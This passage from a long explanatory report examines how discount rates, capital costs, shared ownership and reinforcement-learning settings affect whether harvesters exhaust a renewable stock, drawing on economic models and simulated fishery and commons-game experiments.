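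*Stochastic Growth, Conservation of Capital and Convergence to a Positive Steady State* (Mitra and Roy, 2022) gives an example in which the stock left after each harvest is multiplied by a random number between 0.1 and 2.5. The average is 1.3, which means growth of 30% per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, extinction is certain under the best plan if relative risk aversion is between about 0.5 and 1.42. By the simple rule the stock should survive, because the discount rate is only about 11%. With a discount factor of 0.8, the range of risk aversion that makes extinction certain widens to between about 0.1 and 1.71.

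The 30% average overstates how fast the stock grows over time. A stock that halves and then grows by 50% ends up a quarter smaller, although its average growth over the two periods is zero. Over many periods, the random multipliers in the example compound to growth of only about 5% per period. A harvester with logarithmic benefits leaves 90% of the stock each time, so the stock shrinks by about 5% per period in the long run.

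Greater risk aversion has two opposing effects. It makes the harvester want a steady catch, which is a reason not to run the stock down. But it also makes a certain catch today more attractive than an uncertain one tomorrow. In the example, harvesters with low or high risk aversion conserve the stock, while those in between exhaust it. Mitra and Roy note that economists often set risk aversion near one in their models, which is where extinction is most likely.

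A stock that avoids extinction in this sense may still be in danger. *On risk aversion and the theory of optimal management of renewable resources* (Mitra and Roy, 2011) describes a stock that, when small, grows faster than the discount rate even in the worst years. A sufficiently risk-averse harvester nevertheless takes so much that the stock shrinks in the worst years, whatever its size. The stock is then certain to fall arbitrarily close to zero at some point, though it may recover each time. The model allows recovery even from a fraction of one fish, which is impossible for a real stock.

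### When harvesting needs expensive equipment

A higher discount rate makes future fish less valuable, but it also makes boats more expensive, because the owner could have earned more by investing the money elsewhere. Economists first studied this trade-off in mining. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that a higher discount rate can slow the depletion of a mineral, depending on how much capital it takes to extract the mineral and to produce a substitute. There are always at least two ranges of stock size in which this happens.

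A higher discount rate encourages earlier extraction but also raises the cost of capital. Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, simulated the copper and bituminous coal industries at their estimated discount rates. The two effects roughly cancelled, so changing the discount rate had little effect on extraction.

The same argument applies to a fishery if the owner can rent boats or resell them freely. For the earlier stock, with K = 100, r = 0.05 and a price of 1 per fish, suppose catching a fish costs (5 + 100ρ)/x. The 5 covers crew and fuel, and the 100ρ covers the return forgone on the money tied up in boats. The table compares this with the earlier cost of 10/x.

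| Discount rate | Best stock if the cost is 10/x | Best stock if the cost is (5 + 100ρ)/x |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 | 52.5 |
| 5% | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 16 | 23 |
| 20% | 13 | 30 |
| 50% | 11 | 57 |

When the cost includes boats, the best stock falls to about 23 as the discount rate rises to 8%, then increases at higher rates. An owner who discounts at 50% keeps more fish than one who does not discount, because fishing a smaller stock would not pay for the boats.

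This protection is weaker if the owner has already bought boats that nobody else wants. Leaving them in port saves the cost of crew and fuel but recovers none of the purchase price. While the boats last, the only cost that affects the harvesting decision is 5/x, which makes the best stock at a 20% discount rate between 6 and 7 instead of 30. An agent that harvests a simulated stock without equipment has no capital cost, so a higher discount rate cannot protect the stock in this way.

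## How does sharing a stock change the incentive to deplete it?

Sharing a stock gives each harvester less reason to leave fish in the water, because the others can catch them. In the best-known model, five almost perfectly patient harvesters deplete a stock as much as a single owner with a discount rate of 200% per period would. Harvesters who can punish overfishing may do much better, although in some models only small or very patient groups can cooperate this way.

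### Open access

A sole owner who leaves a fish in the water can catch it later, along with whatever it has added to the stock. If N fishers share the stock and each expects to catch an equal share of next year's fish, a fisher who leaves one fish can expect to get back only 1/N of it and its offspring. With γ = 0.99 and two fishers, leaving the fish is worthwhile only if it adds more than one fish to the stock within a year. With ten fishers, it must add more than nine.

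Under open access, anyone can join the fishery, so N has no limit and the share that each fisher can expect to recover shrinks towards zero. Even a very patient fisher then acts as if the future were worth nothing. According to lecture notes by Diekert (2013), open access leads to the same stock as a sole owner with an infinite discount rate. In the earlier example with a cost of 10/x per fish, the stock falls to 10, where fishing stops being profitable, whether the fishers discount at 1% or 50%. If the cost is below the price and does not depend on the stock, they catch every fish.

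Many stocks have only a few users, such as the countries around a sea. Each user can expect to later harvest some of what it leaves, so its discount rate matters again.

### The fish war

The standard model of this situation comes from Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, who had international disputes over fishing rights in mind. Measure the stock x as a share of its unfished size. In each period every country chooses a catch, c, and receives a payoff of log c. The remaining fish then grow to

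next stock = (x − total catch)^α,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. (It has nothing to do with the exponent on fishing effort in the earlier catch formula.) If α is 0.5 and the countries leave a quarter of the unfished stock, it grows to half by the next period. A smaller α means a faster recovery.

Start with a sole owner. The value of holding a stock x has the form A log x + B, where A and B are constants. An owner who leaves s fish therefore gets

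log(x − s) + γ(αA log s + B).

At the best s, the benefit of catching slightly more now, 1/(x − s), equals the benefit of leaving slightly more, αγA/s. The value of the stock must also be consistent from one period to the next, which requires A = 1 + αγA, or A = 1/(1 − αγ). Substituting this into the first condition gives s = αγx, so the owner leaves the fraction αγ of the stock.

With N equal countries, each one balances the same two benefits, but its own catch is only (x − s)/N. The condition becomes

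N/(x − s) = αγ/[(1 − αγ)s],

and the fraction of the stock left is

s/x = αγ/[N − (N − 1)αγ].

Levhari and Mirman solved the game for two countries, and Okuguchi extended it to any number of countries in 1981. *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the discount rate is constant. The table shows the fraction left for α = 0.5.

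| Discount factor γ | One owner | Two countries | Five countries | Ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 29.0% | 14.1% | 7.6% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| Approaching 1 | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 9.1% |

When α is 0.5, the stock also settles at these percentages of its unfished size. With γ = 0.99, it settles at 16.4% when five countries compete, and each catches about 2.7% of the unfished stock per period. If they managed the stock as a sole owner would and split the catch equally, each would get 5%. All five lose from the competition, but none can do better by catching less on its own.

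### Why patience is not enough

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 almost to 1 hardly changes how many fish the five countries leave uncaught. A country that leaves one more fish gives up the whole fish now, but the other four catch about two-thirds of the resulting gain in the next period. It therefore values the future gain at about a third of what a sole owner would, even if it does not discount the future.

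The effect is the same as raising a sole owner's discount rate. Rearranging the formula shows that N countries with a discount rate of ρ leave as many fish as a sole owner whose discount rate is

Nρ + (N − 1)(1 − α).

For five countries with α = 0.5 and ρ at about 1%, this comes to 205% per period. If the countries were perfectly patient, the first term would disappear, but that would remove only 5 percentage points and leave 200%.

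The stock never dies out in this model, because its proportional growth rate rises without limit as it shrinks. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) therefore also considers a stock that grows at a constant proportional rate. In that case α is 1 in the formula for the fraction left, and the second term above disappears. The stock then survives only if its growth rate is at least Nρ.

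Suppose such a stock grows by 5% a year and each country discounts at 2%. One or two countries would let the stock grow, because their discount rates add up to less than 5%. Three countries would make it shrink by about 0.9% a year, and ten by 12.5% a year. Patience helps here, because ten countries that each discounted at less than 0.5% would let the stock grow. Very patient countries catch only a tiny fraction of a stock that grows at the same rate at any size, so the others take little of what one country leaves.

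In both versions, countries overfish because they respond to a larger stock by catching more. Amir and Nannerup show that if each country must instead commit at the start to a complete schedule of future catches, the countries choose the same total catch as they would by cooperating. When one country saves a fish, the others cannot take any of the gain, so it has the same reason to save as a sole owner.

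Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could ask harvesters to submit binding plans instead of negotiating quotas. No harvester would gain by breaking its plan alone, which should make the scheme easier to enforce. But the result requires predictable growth and a price that does not depend on how much the others catch. If a bad winter forced everyone to revise their plans, they could again respond to the size of the stock, which would restore the incentive to deplete it.

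The evidence is mixed on whether impatient fishers do more damage. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a 2011 study by Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt, which found that less patient Brazilian shrimp fishers used gear more likely to overexploit the fishing grounds. They also cite a 2016 study in Zanzibar that found the opposite. Its explanation was that impatient fishers invest less in equipment and so catch less, which is the effect of capital costs described earlier.

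### When harvesters can punish overfishing

The countries in the fish war respond only to the current stock, though real countries can also remember who overfished. The strategies in the model form a Markov perfect equilibrium, which means that they depend only on the current state and that no country can do better by changing its strategy alone, whatever the state.

Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, lets the countries respond to past catches. They agree on smaller catches, and if any country takes more, they all return to the fish war permanently. The threat is credible because once the others are fighting the fish war, a country does best to join in.

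Cave's condition implies that two countries with α = 0.5 can sustain full cooperation if γ is at least about 0.55. When the condition is extended to larger groups, the threshold rises only to about 0.60 for five countries and stays below two-thirds for any number. Five countries with γ = 0.99 could therefore leave 49.5% of the stock instead of 16.4% by making their catches depend on past behaviour.

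Once a country has cheated, everyone would be better off forgiving it than carrying out the threat, so the threat does little to deter a country that expects forgiveness. Cave therefore also looked for agreements that would survive renegotiation. Cave concluded that threats can make all the countries better off, but that repeated or severe cheating limits how far they can cooperate.

### How large a group can cooperate?

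Punishment is unusually harsh in the fish war model because each country's payoff is the logarithm of its catch. As the number of countries grows, each one's catch in a fish war shrinks towards zero, so its payoff falls without limit. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, found that group size matters much more when harvesters care about ordinary profit.

In Hannesson's model, N identical harvesters share a stock and split the profit equally while they cooperate. A defector waits until the others have taken their agreed catch, then fishes the stock down until the next fish would not cover the cost of catching it. The others notice after one period, and from then on everyone fishes the stock down to that break-even level every period.

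Write π₀ for the group's profit per period under cooperation, π* for its profit per period under punishment, and D for the defector's extra profit in the first period. Cooperating is worth

(π₀/N)/(1 − γ)

to each harvester. Defecting is worth

π₀/N + D + [γ/(1 − γ)]π*/N.

Cooperation is the better choice if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

N < [γ/(1 − γ)] × (π₀ − π*)/D.

The condition depends on group size because a defector keeps all of D but bears only 1/N of the later loss. As the number of harvesters grows, a larger share of that loss falls on others.

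One of Hannesson's cases matches the earlier worked example with a cost of 10/x per fish, except that the intrinsic growth rate is 20%. The largest group that can cooperate is 2 at γ = 0.9, 3 at γ = 0.95 and 15 at γ = 0.99. The table gives the quantities behind these results.

| γ | Stock left under cooperation | Profit under cooperation, π₀ | Profit under punishment, π* | Gain from defecting, D | Upper limit on N |
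|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.7 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 44.3 | 3.88 | 0.14 | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 52.5 | 4.08 | 0.14 | 25.9 | 15.0 |

Patience makes the later losses count for more, but a patient group also keeps a larger stock, which gives a defector more to take. The first effect is much stronger. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the weight on those losses, γ/(1 − γ), rises from 9 to 99, while the gain from defecting roughly doubles.

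A slow-growing stock is harder to share. According to Hannesson, raising the growth rate from 20% to 50% about doubles the largest group that can sustain cooperation. If the stock grows at only 5%, as in the earlier worked example, the limit at γ = 0.95 is about 1.9 harvesters, so even two could not sustain cooperation. A sole owner at the same γ would still keep about 24 fish.

High fishing costs make cooperation easier to sustain, because they leave less for a defector to gain. Differences in cost make it harder, because a harvester with lower costs can fish the stock down to a level where the others make no profit, and then have the fishery to itself. Hannesson found that a fairly small cost advantage can cut the largest cooperating group to not much more than two harvesters.

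The punishment can be finite, but it may have to last a long time. In the case with γ = 0.95, Hannesson's formula requires at least 16 periods of punishment to deter defection in a group of two, and 34 in a group of three. The formula leaves out the time the stock then needs to recover, which would further deter defection.

Hannesson thought discount rates of 5% to 10% were realistic. He was moderately hopeful about stocks that only a few countries share, such as the fish of Georges Bank, between the United States and Canada. He was much less hopeful about the high seas, where boat owners can register under foreign flags and there are many potential users.

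*Counteracting the tragedy of the commons in an imperfect world* (2024), a more recent study of the fish war, reaches a different conclusion about group size. It examines agreements in which countries take some time to notice cheating, and reports that larger groups can tolerate longer delays, so adding players makes an agreement more stable. The logarithmic payoffs probably account for much of the difference. With ordinary profit, punishment can at most reduce a harvester's income to about zero, which is a small loss for a member of a large group who was already earning little.

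In the models above, one defection ends cooperation for everyone. *Partial International Coordination in the Great Fish War* (Kwon, 2006) instead models a coalition whose remaining members keep cooperating after a country leaves. No coalition of more than two countries can last in this model, because a country that leaves benefits from the restraint of those that stay.

Alderborn and Marín-Solano found an exception for countries with a strong bias towards the present. Such a country multiplies all future payoffs by a factor β, on top of its usual discounting. If β is small enough, a coalition of all the countries can be stable. This may not protect the stock much, since a biased coalition also catches more. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, full cooperation leaves 8.9% of the stock, about half of what five unbiased countries leave when they compete.

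### Is overharvesting inevitable without memory?

Harvesters who respond only to the current stock can harvest too little as well as too much. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied games like Levhari and Mirman's and found a Markov perfect equilibrium in which the players underharvest. Akao and Sorger (2012) explain that the stock in this example settles above the level that would be best for the group, whereas in Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium it settles below that level.

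In a simpler example of how this can happen, two fishers share the bay from earlier, where K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.2. Fishing is free, every tonne is worth the same, and either fisher could catch the whole stock. Both have γ = 0.99 and follow the same rule. If the stock is at least 832 tonnes, each catches half of the amount above 800 tonnes. If it is smaller, each tries to catch all of it.

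The 800 tonnes they leave grow by 32 a year, so each fisher catches 16 tonnes a year. A fisher who took the other 800 tonnes would gain them now but lose 16 tonnes a year forever, which are worth 16 × 99 = 1,584 tonnes today. Taking a little extra is no better, because the next stock would then be below 832 and both fishers would race to empty the bay. Once the race starts, neither has a reason to hold back, since the other will catch whatever is left.

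Neither fisher needs to remember anything, because a low stock is enough to trigger the punishment. But they leave far more fish than is best for them. A sole owner would leave about 475 tonnes and catch about 50 a year. By doing the same, the fishers could each catch about 25 tonnes a year instead of 16, but neither can bring this about alone.

Two fishers who always try to empty the bay are also in equilibrium. The stock's future therefore depends on what each fisher expects the other to do, as well as on the growth curve and the discount rate.

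How much such rules can achieve still depends on the fishers' patience. A fisher who takes the remaining stock S gains S once and loses a share of the growth, F(S)/N, in every later year. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the stock's proportional growth rate, F(S)/S, is at least Nρ. At 475 tonnes the bay's stock grows by 10.5% a year, so up to ten fishers with γ = 0.99 could keep it there. With γ = 0.9, two fishers would need growth of at least 22%, and the stock never grows by more than 20%. A sole owner with the same γ would keep 222 tonnes.

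These rules can also fail when nobody cheats. If a bad winter reduced the stock from 832 tonnes to 831, both fishers would empty the bay. Dutta and Sundaram proved that Markov perfect equilibria in their games always give the players less than they could achieve together, even when the stock is not overharvested.

*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* finds infinitely many equilibria for a sufficiently productive stock. All of them involve overharvesting, but some keep the stock very close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough players, harvesting as fast as possible is also an equilibrium.

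### Why the models disagree

The models reach different results mainly because they allow different responses to a change in the stock. In Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium, each country's catch rises smoothly with the stock, so the others always take part of what one country saves. In the bay example, a small drop in the stock causes a sudden jump in the catch, and the fishers hold back to avoid that jump. Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) found the same contrast in a related game where countries invest in a shared good such as a stable climate. The only equilibrium with smooth strategies was worse for every player than any other equilibrium.

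Players may also show restraint when they cannot respond at all, as in Amir and Nannerup's version with binding plans. *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem* (Joosten, 2011) studies two fishers who each choose their gear once and then keep it. One type of gear lets the stock recover fully, and the other catches more at first but damages the stock. In the main example, very impatient fishers both choose the harmful gear and prefer that outcome to mutual restraint. Slightly more patient fishers still choose it, although both would gain from mutual restraint. With more patience, one of the two chooses the harmless gear, and with enough patience both do. If one fisher is much more patient than the other, the patient one usually chooses the harmless gear while the other takes advantage by choosing the harmful gear.

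Free entry removes most of these possibilities, because newcomers have made no commitments and may arrive faster than anyone can punish them. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade tragedy and the commons*, apply this reasoning to countries whose governments try to restrict harvesting. They find that a country ends up with open access in practice if it has many potential short-lived harvesters, a slow-growing resource and a government with little power to punish. Countries with stronger enforcement protect the resource when its price is high, since harvesters then have more to lose by cheating, but can still end up with open access when the price is low.

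## Does a single learning agent harvest as the theory says it should?

In simulated fisheries, single learning agents usually come close to the best harvesting rule that researchers can calculate. But the main experiments use stocks that are worth conserving, so they show that an agent can learn restraint but leave open whether it also learns to wipe out a stock when doing so is optimal in theory.

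An agent can also deplete a stock that its programmer meant to keep, either because the programmer set γ without thinking of it as an interest rate or because the agent knows that the simulation ends on a fixed date.

### How a training setting becomes an interest rate

The Q-learning update multiplies the estimated value of the next state by γ, so the agent values a fish left in the water at γ times what it will be worth one step later. With γ = 0.99, leaving it is worthwhile only if its value grows by more than about 1% in that step. Deep reinforcement learning discounts future value in the same way.

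The general rule in *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, which is −ln γ per step for a learning agent. If what the agent leaves grows by a factor of A each step, and the reward is proportional to the amount taken, the agent should take everything at once when γA is below 1 and never take anything when γA is above 1. In a logistic stock, crowding prevents this endless postponement.

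In economics, the discount rate usually represents a preference or the return on other investments. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that in reinforcement learning, γ is mostly a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, which programmers choose for computational convenience. For example, a lower γ can make learning more reliable when data are scarce. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that keeps the agent from fitting its estimates too closely to limited data.

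The learning update uses the discount factor in the same way whatever the reason for choosing it. Suppose the owner of the bay has a discount factor of 0.99 a year, but the programmer trains the agent at 0.9 to make learning steadier. As before, the agent cuts the stock from 550 tonnes to 222 and then catches about 35 a year. At the owner's discount factor, that plan is worth about 3,750, while the owner's best plan keeps about 475 tonnes and is worth about 5,010. An agent trained at 0.83 would take the whole stock, a plan worth only 550.

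### Why the length of a step matters

For a stock with an intrinsic growth rate of 0.5 a year, linear payoffs and no harvesting costs, the best stock to hold at a given γ depends on how often the agent makes decisions. With one decision a year, γ = 0.99 means a discount rate of about 1% a year, and the best stock is 0.49K. With one decision a week, the same γ applies 52 times a year, so the continuous discount rate is 52 × (−ln 0.99), or about 0.52 a year. That is higher than the stock's growth rate, so the best stock is zero.

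The table gives the best stock for this growth rate at other settings.

| Time between decisions | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.45K | 0.49K | 0.50K |
| One month | 0 | 0.38K | 0.49K |
| One week | 0 | 0 | 0.45K |
| One day | 0 | 0 | 0.13K |

The fish grow at the same speed in every row. A programmer might shorten the steps without changing γ, so that the agent can respond faster when the stock declines, and thereby make it too impatient to leave any fish unharvested. A weekly agent would need a γ of about 0.9998 to be as patient as a yearly agent with γ = 0.99.

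An agent that makes weekly decisions with γ = 0.99 also has little incentive to rebuild a depleted stock. If harvesting stops when the stock is at 5% of carrying capacity, the stock takes about six years to reach 50%. That is more than 300 steps, so a catch at that point has less than 5% of the weight of an equal catch today.

With weekly steps, the threshold for this stock is a γ of about 0.9904, so 0.99 is just low enough to favor depletion. Harvesting costs could still protect some of the fish, as they do when a human owner has a high discount rate.

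### When the agent knows the end is coming

Fish left after the last step earn the agent nothing. An agent in the bay with γ = 0.99 and yearly steps therefore does best to hold the stock at about 475 tonnes until the final year, then catch all 525 tonnes it finds. Even an agent that does not discount at all would hold the stock at 500 tonnes and then clear the bay in the final year.

The damage can start earlier if the fleet is small. A fleet that can catch at most 100 tonnes a year would need about eight years to empty a bay that starts with 525 tonnes of fish, so the agent would start overfishing about eight years before the end.

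Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012), in *Playing games against nature*, ran into this problem when calculating a 33-year plan for Pacific halibut in part of the Gulf of Alaska. They assumed a discount rate of 5% a year and the worst plausible conditions for the fish. Their best plan calls for a large catch in the last year, because nothing in the calculation rewards leaving fish behind. Some halibut would survive, since by the paper's cost figures fishing stops being profitable once the stock falls to about 70 million pounds.

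That final catch contributed less than 8% of the plan's discounted revenue. Ermon and colleagues removed the effect with a rolling horizon, in which the manager makes a new 33-year plan each year but carries out only its first year, and so never reaches a plan's final year. This reduced revenue over the 33 years from about $905 million to $874 million, still well above the $707 million from historical harvest rates.

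A learning agent can time a final harvest only if it can tell how much time remains. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares agents that see the remaining time with agents that do not. To an agent that does not see it, the episode appears to have some chance of ending in any state.

That chance acts as extra discounting. If the simulation continues with probability q after each step, the agent should weight the next step by q × γ. Suppose an agent fishes the stock with r = 0.5 in weekly steps, with γ = 0.995. If the simulation never ends, the best stock is 0.24K. If it ends after 200 weeks and the agent has no clock, the chance of stopping is roughly 0.5% per step, so q × γ is about 0.990 and the best stock is zero.

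Programmers can discourage the agent from catching all the remaining fish at the end of a simulation by including the estimated value of the next state in the last update, as if the simulation continued. They can also reward the agent for each fish left at the end, but this prevents a final clearance only if the reward is at least as large as the profit from catching that fish.

### A first test against the best rule

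Constant escapement is a clear standard for judging a learned policy, and recent work still uses it as the benchmark. For example, *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) applies it to a discounted harvesting problem in which costs depend on the stock.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent to set yearly quotas for a simulated stock with random growth, using TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm suited to continuous actions. The agent had no access to the growth equation. The best policy was constant escapement with a threshold of 0.5.

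The agent learned to stop fishing when the stock was below 0.5, but above that level it caught slightly less than the best policy would. Over 100 simulations, its total reward was indistinguishable from the best policy's, although it kept a slightly larger stock. Its quotas differed most from the best policy's when the stock was large, which rarely happened in the simulations.

Matching the best reward is a weak test of whether an agent keeps the right amount of fish. A logistic stock at 55% of its carrying capacity grows only 1% less than one at 50%, so an agent can miss the best stock by a tenth and lose little reward. This small difference in reward is more dangerous when discounting is heavy. At the 4% discount rate in the earlier worked example, a small error could lead an agent to clear the stock.

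Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also compared the trained agent's quotas with actual catches of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The hake stock declined sharply over those years, while catches fell only in proportion. The agent would have set much lower quotas in most years and eventually closed the fishery. The researchers note that nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. But the agent's rule responds more strongly to a shrinking stock than the managers did.

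In a second experiment, the agent paid to protect an ecosystem that was drifting towards a tipping point. A fixed rule, used for comparison, spent just enough each year to cancel the drift. The agent spent more at first and overtook the fixed rule after about 200 steps. In 3 of 100 simulations, the ecosystem almost completely collapsed and the agent stopped paying to save it. Cropper found a similar incentive for the owner of a stock close to its point of no return.

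The researchers did not vary γ in either experiment. Its value could have mattered a great deal in the second, because a reward 200 steps away has a weight of 13% at γ = 0.99 and almost none at 0.95. The fishery results show that a learner can find a good conserving policy when one exists, but not how far the stock would fall as γ fell, or whether the agent would clear it at the point the theory predicts.

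### Heavy fishing near collapse

*Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) tested learned policies in four simulated ecosystems. The simplest had one harvested species. The others added a competitor and a predator, and in the last one the growth rate of a harvested species halved over the first 100 years. Each simulation ran for up to 200 years with one decision a year.

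The researchers trained the agents with PPO, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a policy in small steps to favor actions that turned out better than expected. They compared the agents with constant escapement and with a rule of catching a fixed share of the stock each year. They tuned both rules by simulating many possible settings, to make the comparison fair, and then evaluated each policy in 100 simulations.

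In the one-species model, the agent learned something close to constant escapement and did much better than the fixed-share rule. With three species and one fishery, all the policies did about equally well. When two species were harvested, the agent earned more than either rule and rarely caused a collapse. In that case, the fixed-share rule unexpectedly beat constant escapement, but it could avoid collapses only by giving up a considerable part of the catch.

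Most collapses in the last model involved the predator, which nobody harvested. The agent learned to fish less when the predator became scarce. It had good reason to, because the simulation ended as soon as any species fell to 0.05, compared with a natural range of about 0.5 to 1. The agent then lost all future catches and received a penalty of 100 divided by the year of the collapse. Without these consequences, it might have gained from the predator's collapse, because the predator ate the fish it was trying to catch.

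Under the one-species policy, the agent stopped fishing just below its target stock, as it should, but fished heavily again at some very low stock sizes. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think this came from early training, when the agent often drove the stock close to collapse. If a collapse is coming anyway, the agent earns more by catching the remaining fish first. Later in training, the stock rarely fell that low, so the agent had few chances to learn a better response.

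A policy can perform very well in ordinary simulations and still endanger the stock after an unusually bad year. The average reward barely reflects the problem, because the agent seldom reaches the states in which it behaves badly. Starting some training runs from a nearly depleted stock would give the agent experience of those states.

But part of the heavy fishing may have been the right response to the simulation. The one-species model includes a fixed population of predators. If that population is 1, which fits the researchers' description of the model as close to a tipping point, the published parameters imply that an unfished stock below about 0.37 shrinks on average toward a level slightly below 0.05, where the simulation ends. The agent would then benefit from leaving the last fish in the water only if a lucky shock rescued the stock. The experiment does not separate this incentive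 from an error in learning.

The researchers kept γ at 0.99, the default in their training software, throughout. Under the same assumption about predators, and ignoring random shocks, the one-species stock grows by at most about 2% a year at any size above 0.05. Without the penalty, clearing the stock would be the best plan at any γ below about 0.98. Lowering γ slightly could have tested the theory directly, but the penalty would have complicated the result by giving even an impatient agent a reason to avoid collapse.

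### A more realistic fishery

*Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether learned policies still help when the manager cannot see the whole population. It simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada, using a model with 20 age classes. In most years the number of young fish varies moderately, but each year has a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the normal number.

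The two agents chose what share of the vulnerable fish to catch each year, using surveys with random errors of about 10%. One saw only the estimated biomass, and the other also saw the average weight of the fish. Both were trained with PPO and compared with three simpler rules. The first rule was to catch a fixed share each year. The second was a precautionary formula, recommended by the Canadian government, that reduces fishing when biomass is low. The third was the same kind of formula with its three parameters tuned by computer.

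They repeated the comparison for three goals: the largest total catch, a steadier catch, and the largest catch of fish over ten years old. The table gives the average score over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Harvesting rule | Total catch | Steadier catch | Large fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Government formula | 229 | 365 | 91 |
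| Tuned formula | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Agent that sees biomass | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Agent that sees biomass and weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The learned policies did no better than the tuned formula on total catch. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between simulations, which had a standard deviation of about 25. Policies with very different fishing patterns earned almost the same reward, so here too the reward is a poor indicator of how an agent treats the stock.

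The agent that saw average weight had a clear advantage only when large fish were the goal, scoring about 30% higher than the next best rule. After a year with many young fish, it largely stopped fishing and waited for them to grow. It then caught as much as about three-quarters of the vulnerable fish in a year, typically 8 to 15 years after those young fish entered the population.

The researchers scored each policy by adding up its results over the 1,000 years without discounting. Depleting the population early would have meant losing centuries of catches, so the goal itself strongly favoured conservation. *Resource Extraction from a Stochastic Population with Harvesting Quotas* (2026) notes that any strategy that depletes the population is automatically suboptimal when the goal is a long-run average.

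The paper's parameter γ, set to 0.6, measures aversion to uneven catches, not delay. The researchers did not compare discount factors. Their results show what learning can add when fish differ in age and surveys are imperfect, but not how an impatient agent would manage the same lakes.

### Learning from a single run

The agents in these studies trained in simulation before the researchers evaluated them. PPO made 6 million decisions, one per simulated year, while training on the walleye model, far more experience than any real fishery could provide. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) instead counted the losses agents incurred while still learning.

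The test used a logistic fishery with random shocks and lasted 500 steps. Rawat measured regret, the total reward an agent lost compared with one that knew the true growth equation and planned with it. A learner that estimated the growth equation from its own catches, then planned with the estimate, had a regret of about 15, compared with about 275 for tabular Q-learning.

Q-learning still did better than a cautious rule with no learning, which had a regret of 447. A harvester that maximized each step's profit and ignored the effect on the stock had the largest regret, 753. That harvester behaves like an agent with γ = 0, so its regret shows how poorly complete impatience can perform by a more patient standard. Rawat compared learning methods rather than discount factors, so the comparison does not show what happens at the values between 0 and 1 that programmers normally use.

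In this test, the planning learner did better partly because it assumed the correct form of the growth equation and had only a few numbers to estimate. With the wrong equation, it could confidently plan harvests for a stock that behaves differently from the real one.

Rawat also warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign of failure. If a trained agent empties a simulated stock, the programmer needs to find out whether γ or the training is responsible. In a small simulation, the programmer can calculate the best policy directly, using the same γ, step length and end date. If that policy preserves the stock, better training may solve the problem. If it also empties the stock, the programmer needs to change one of those settings or the reward.

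## When do groups of learning agents exhaust a shared stock?

Groups of learning agents tend to exhaust a shared stock when each agent learns only from its own harvest, the group is too large for an agent to gain from its own restraint, and no agent can keep the others away. In the best-known experiment, the agents are patient enough that a lone agent would conserve the stock, so the depletion comes mainly from sharing. Discounting matters more when the stock regrows slowly relative to the length of a time step.

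### The commons game

The best-known experiment is the 2017 commons game of Perolat and colleagues. Twelve agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. The probability that an apple grows back at an empty site depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
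| 5 or more | 0.1 |

If the agents eat every apple in an area, it stays bare until the end of the episode. An episode is one run of the game and lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map resets. The researchers designed the main map so that one agent could not clear it alone but several easily could.

Agents can also "tag" each other with a beam that removes anyone it hits for 25 steps. Tagging brings no direct reward or penalty, but the tagged agent can't collect apples while it is gone, and the tagger spends time aiming.

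Each agent learns independently, training its own neural network with Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.99. The agents act randomly at first and rely more on what they have learned as training goes on, but they still choose at random at least 10% of the time.

### Collapse and recovery

Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents were still clumsy, and their total harvest was near its peak. They learned to head for areas with many apples and stopped using the beam, which gave them no benefit at that stage.

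From about episode 900, the agents were so good at finding apples that they took every apple on the map in every episode. At the worst point, the apples ran out about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected fewer than half as many as when they had acted at random.

Harvests began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above their original level. The agents had learned that when apples are scarce, tagging a rival leaves more for the tagger. They then began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. With some agents always out of the game, fewer harvested at once, and the apples had time to grow back.

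A little tagging is enough to reduce the group substantially. Six agents can keep the other six out of the game if each tags one of them every 25 steps.

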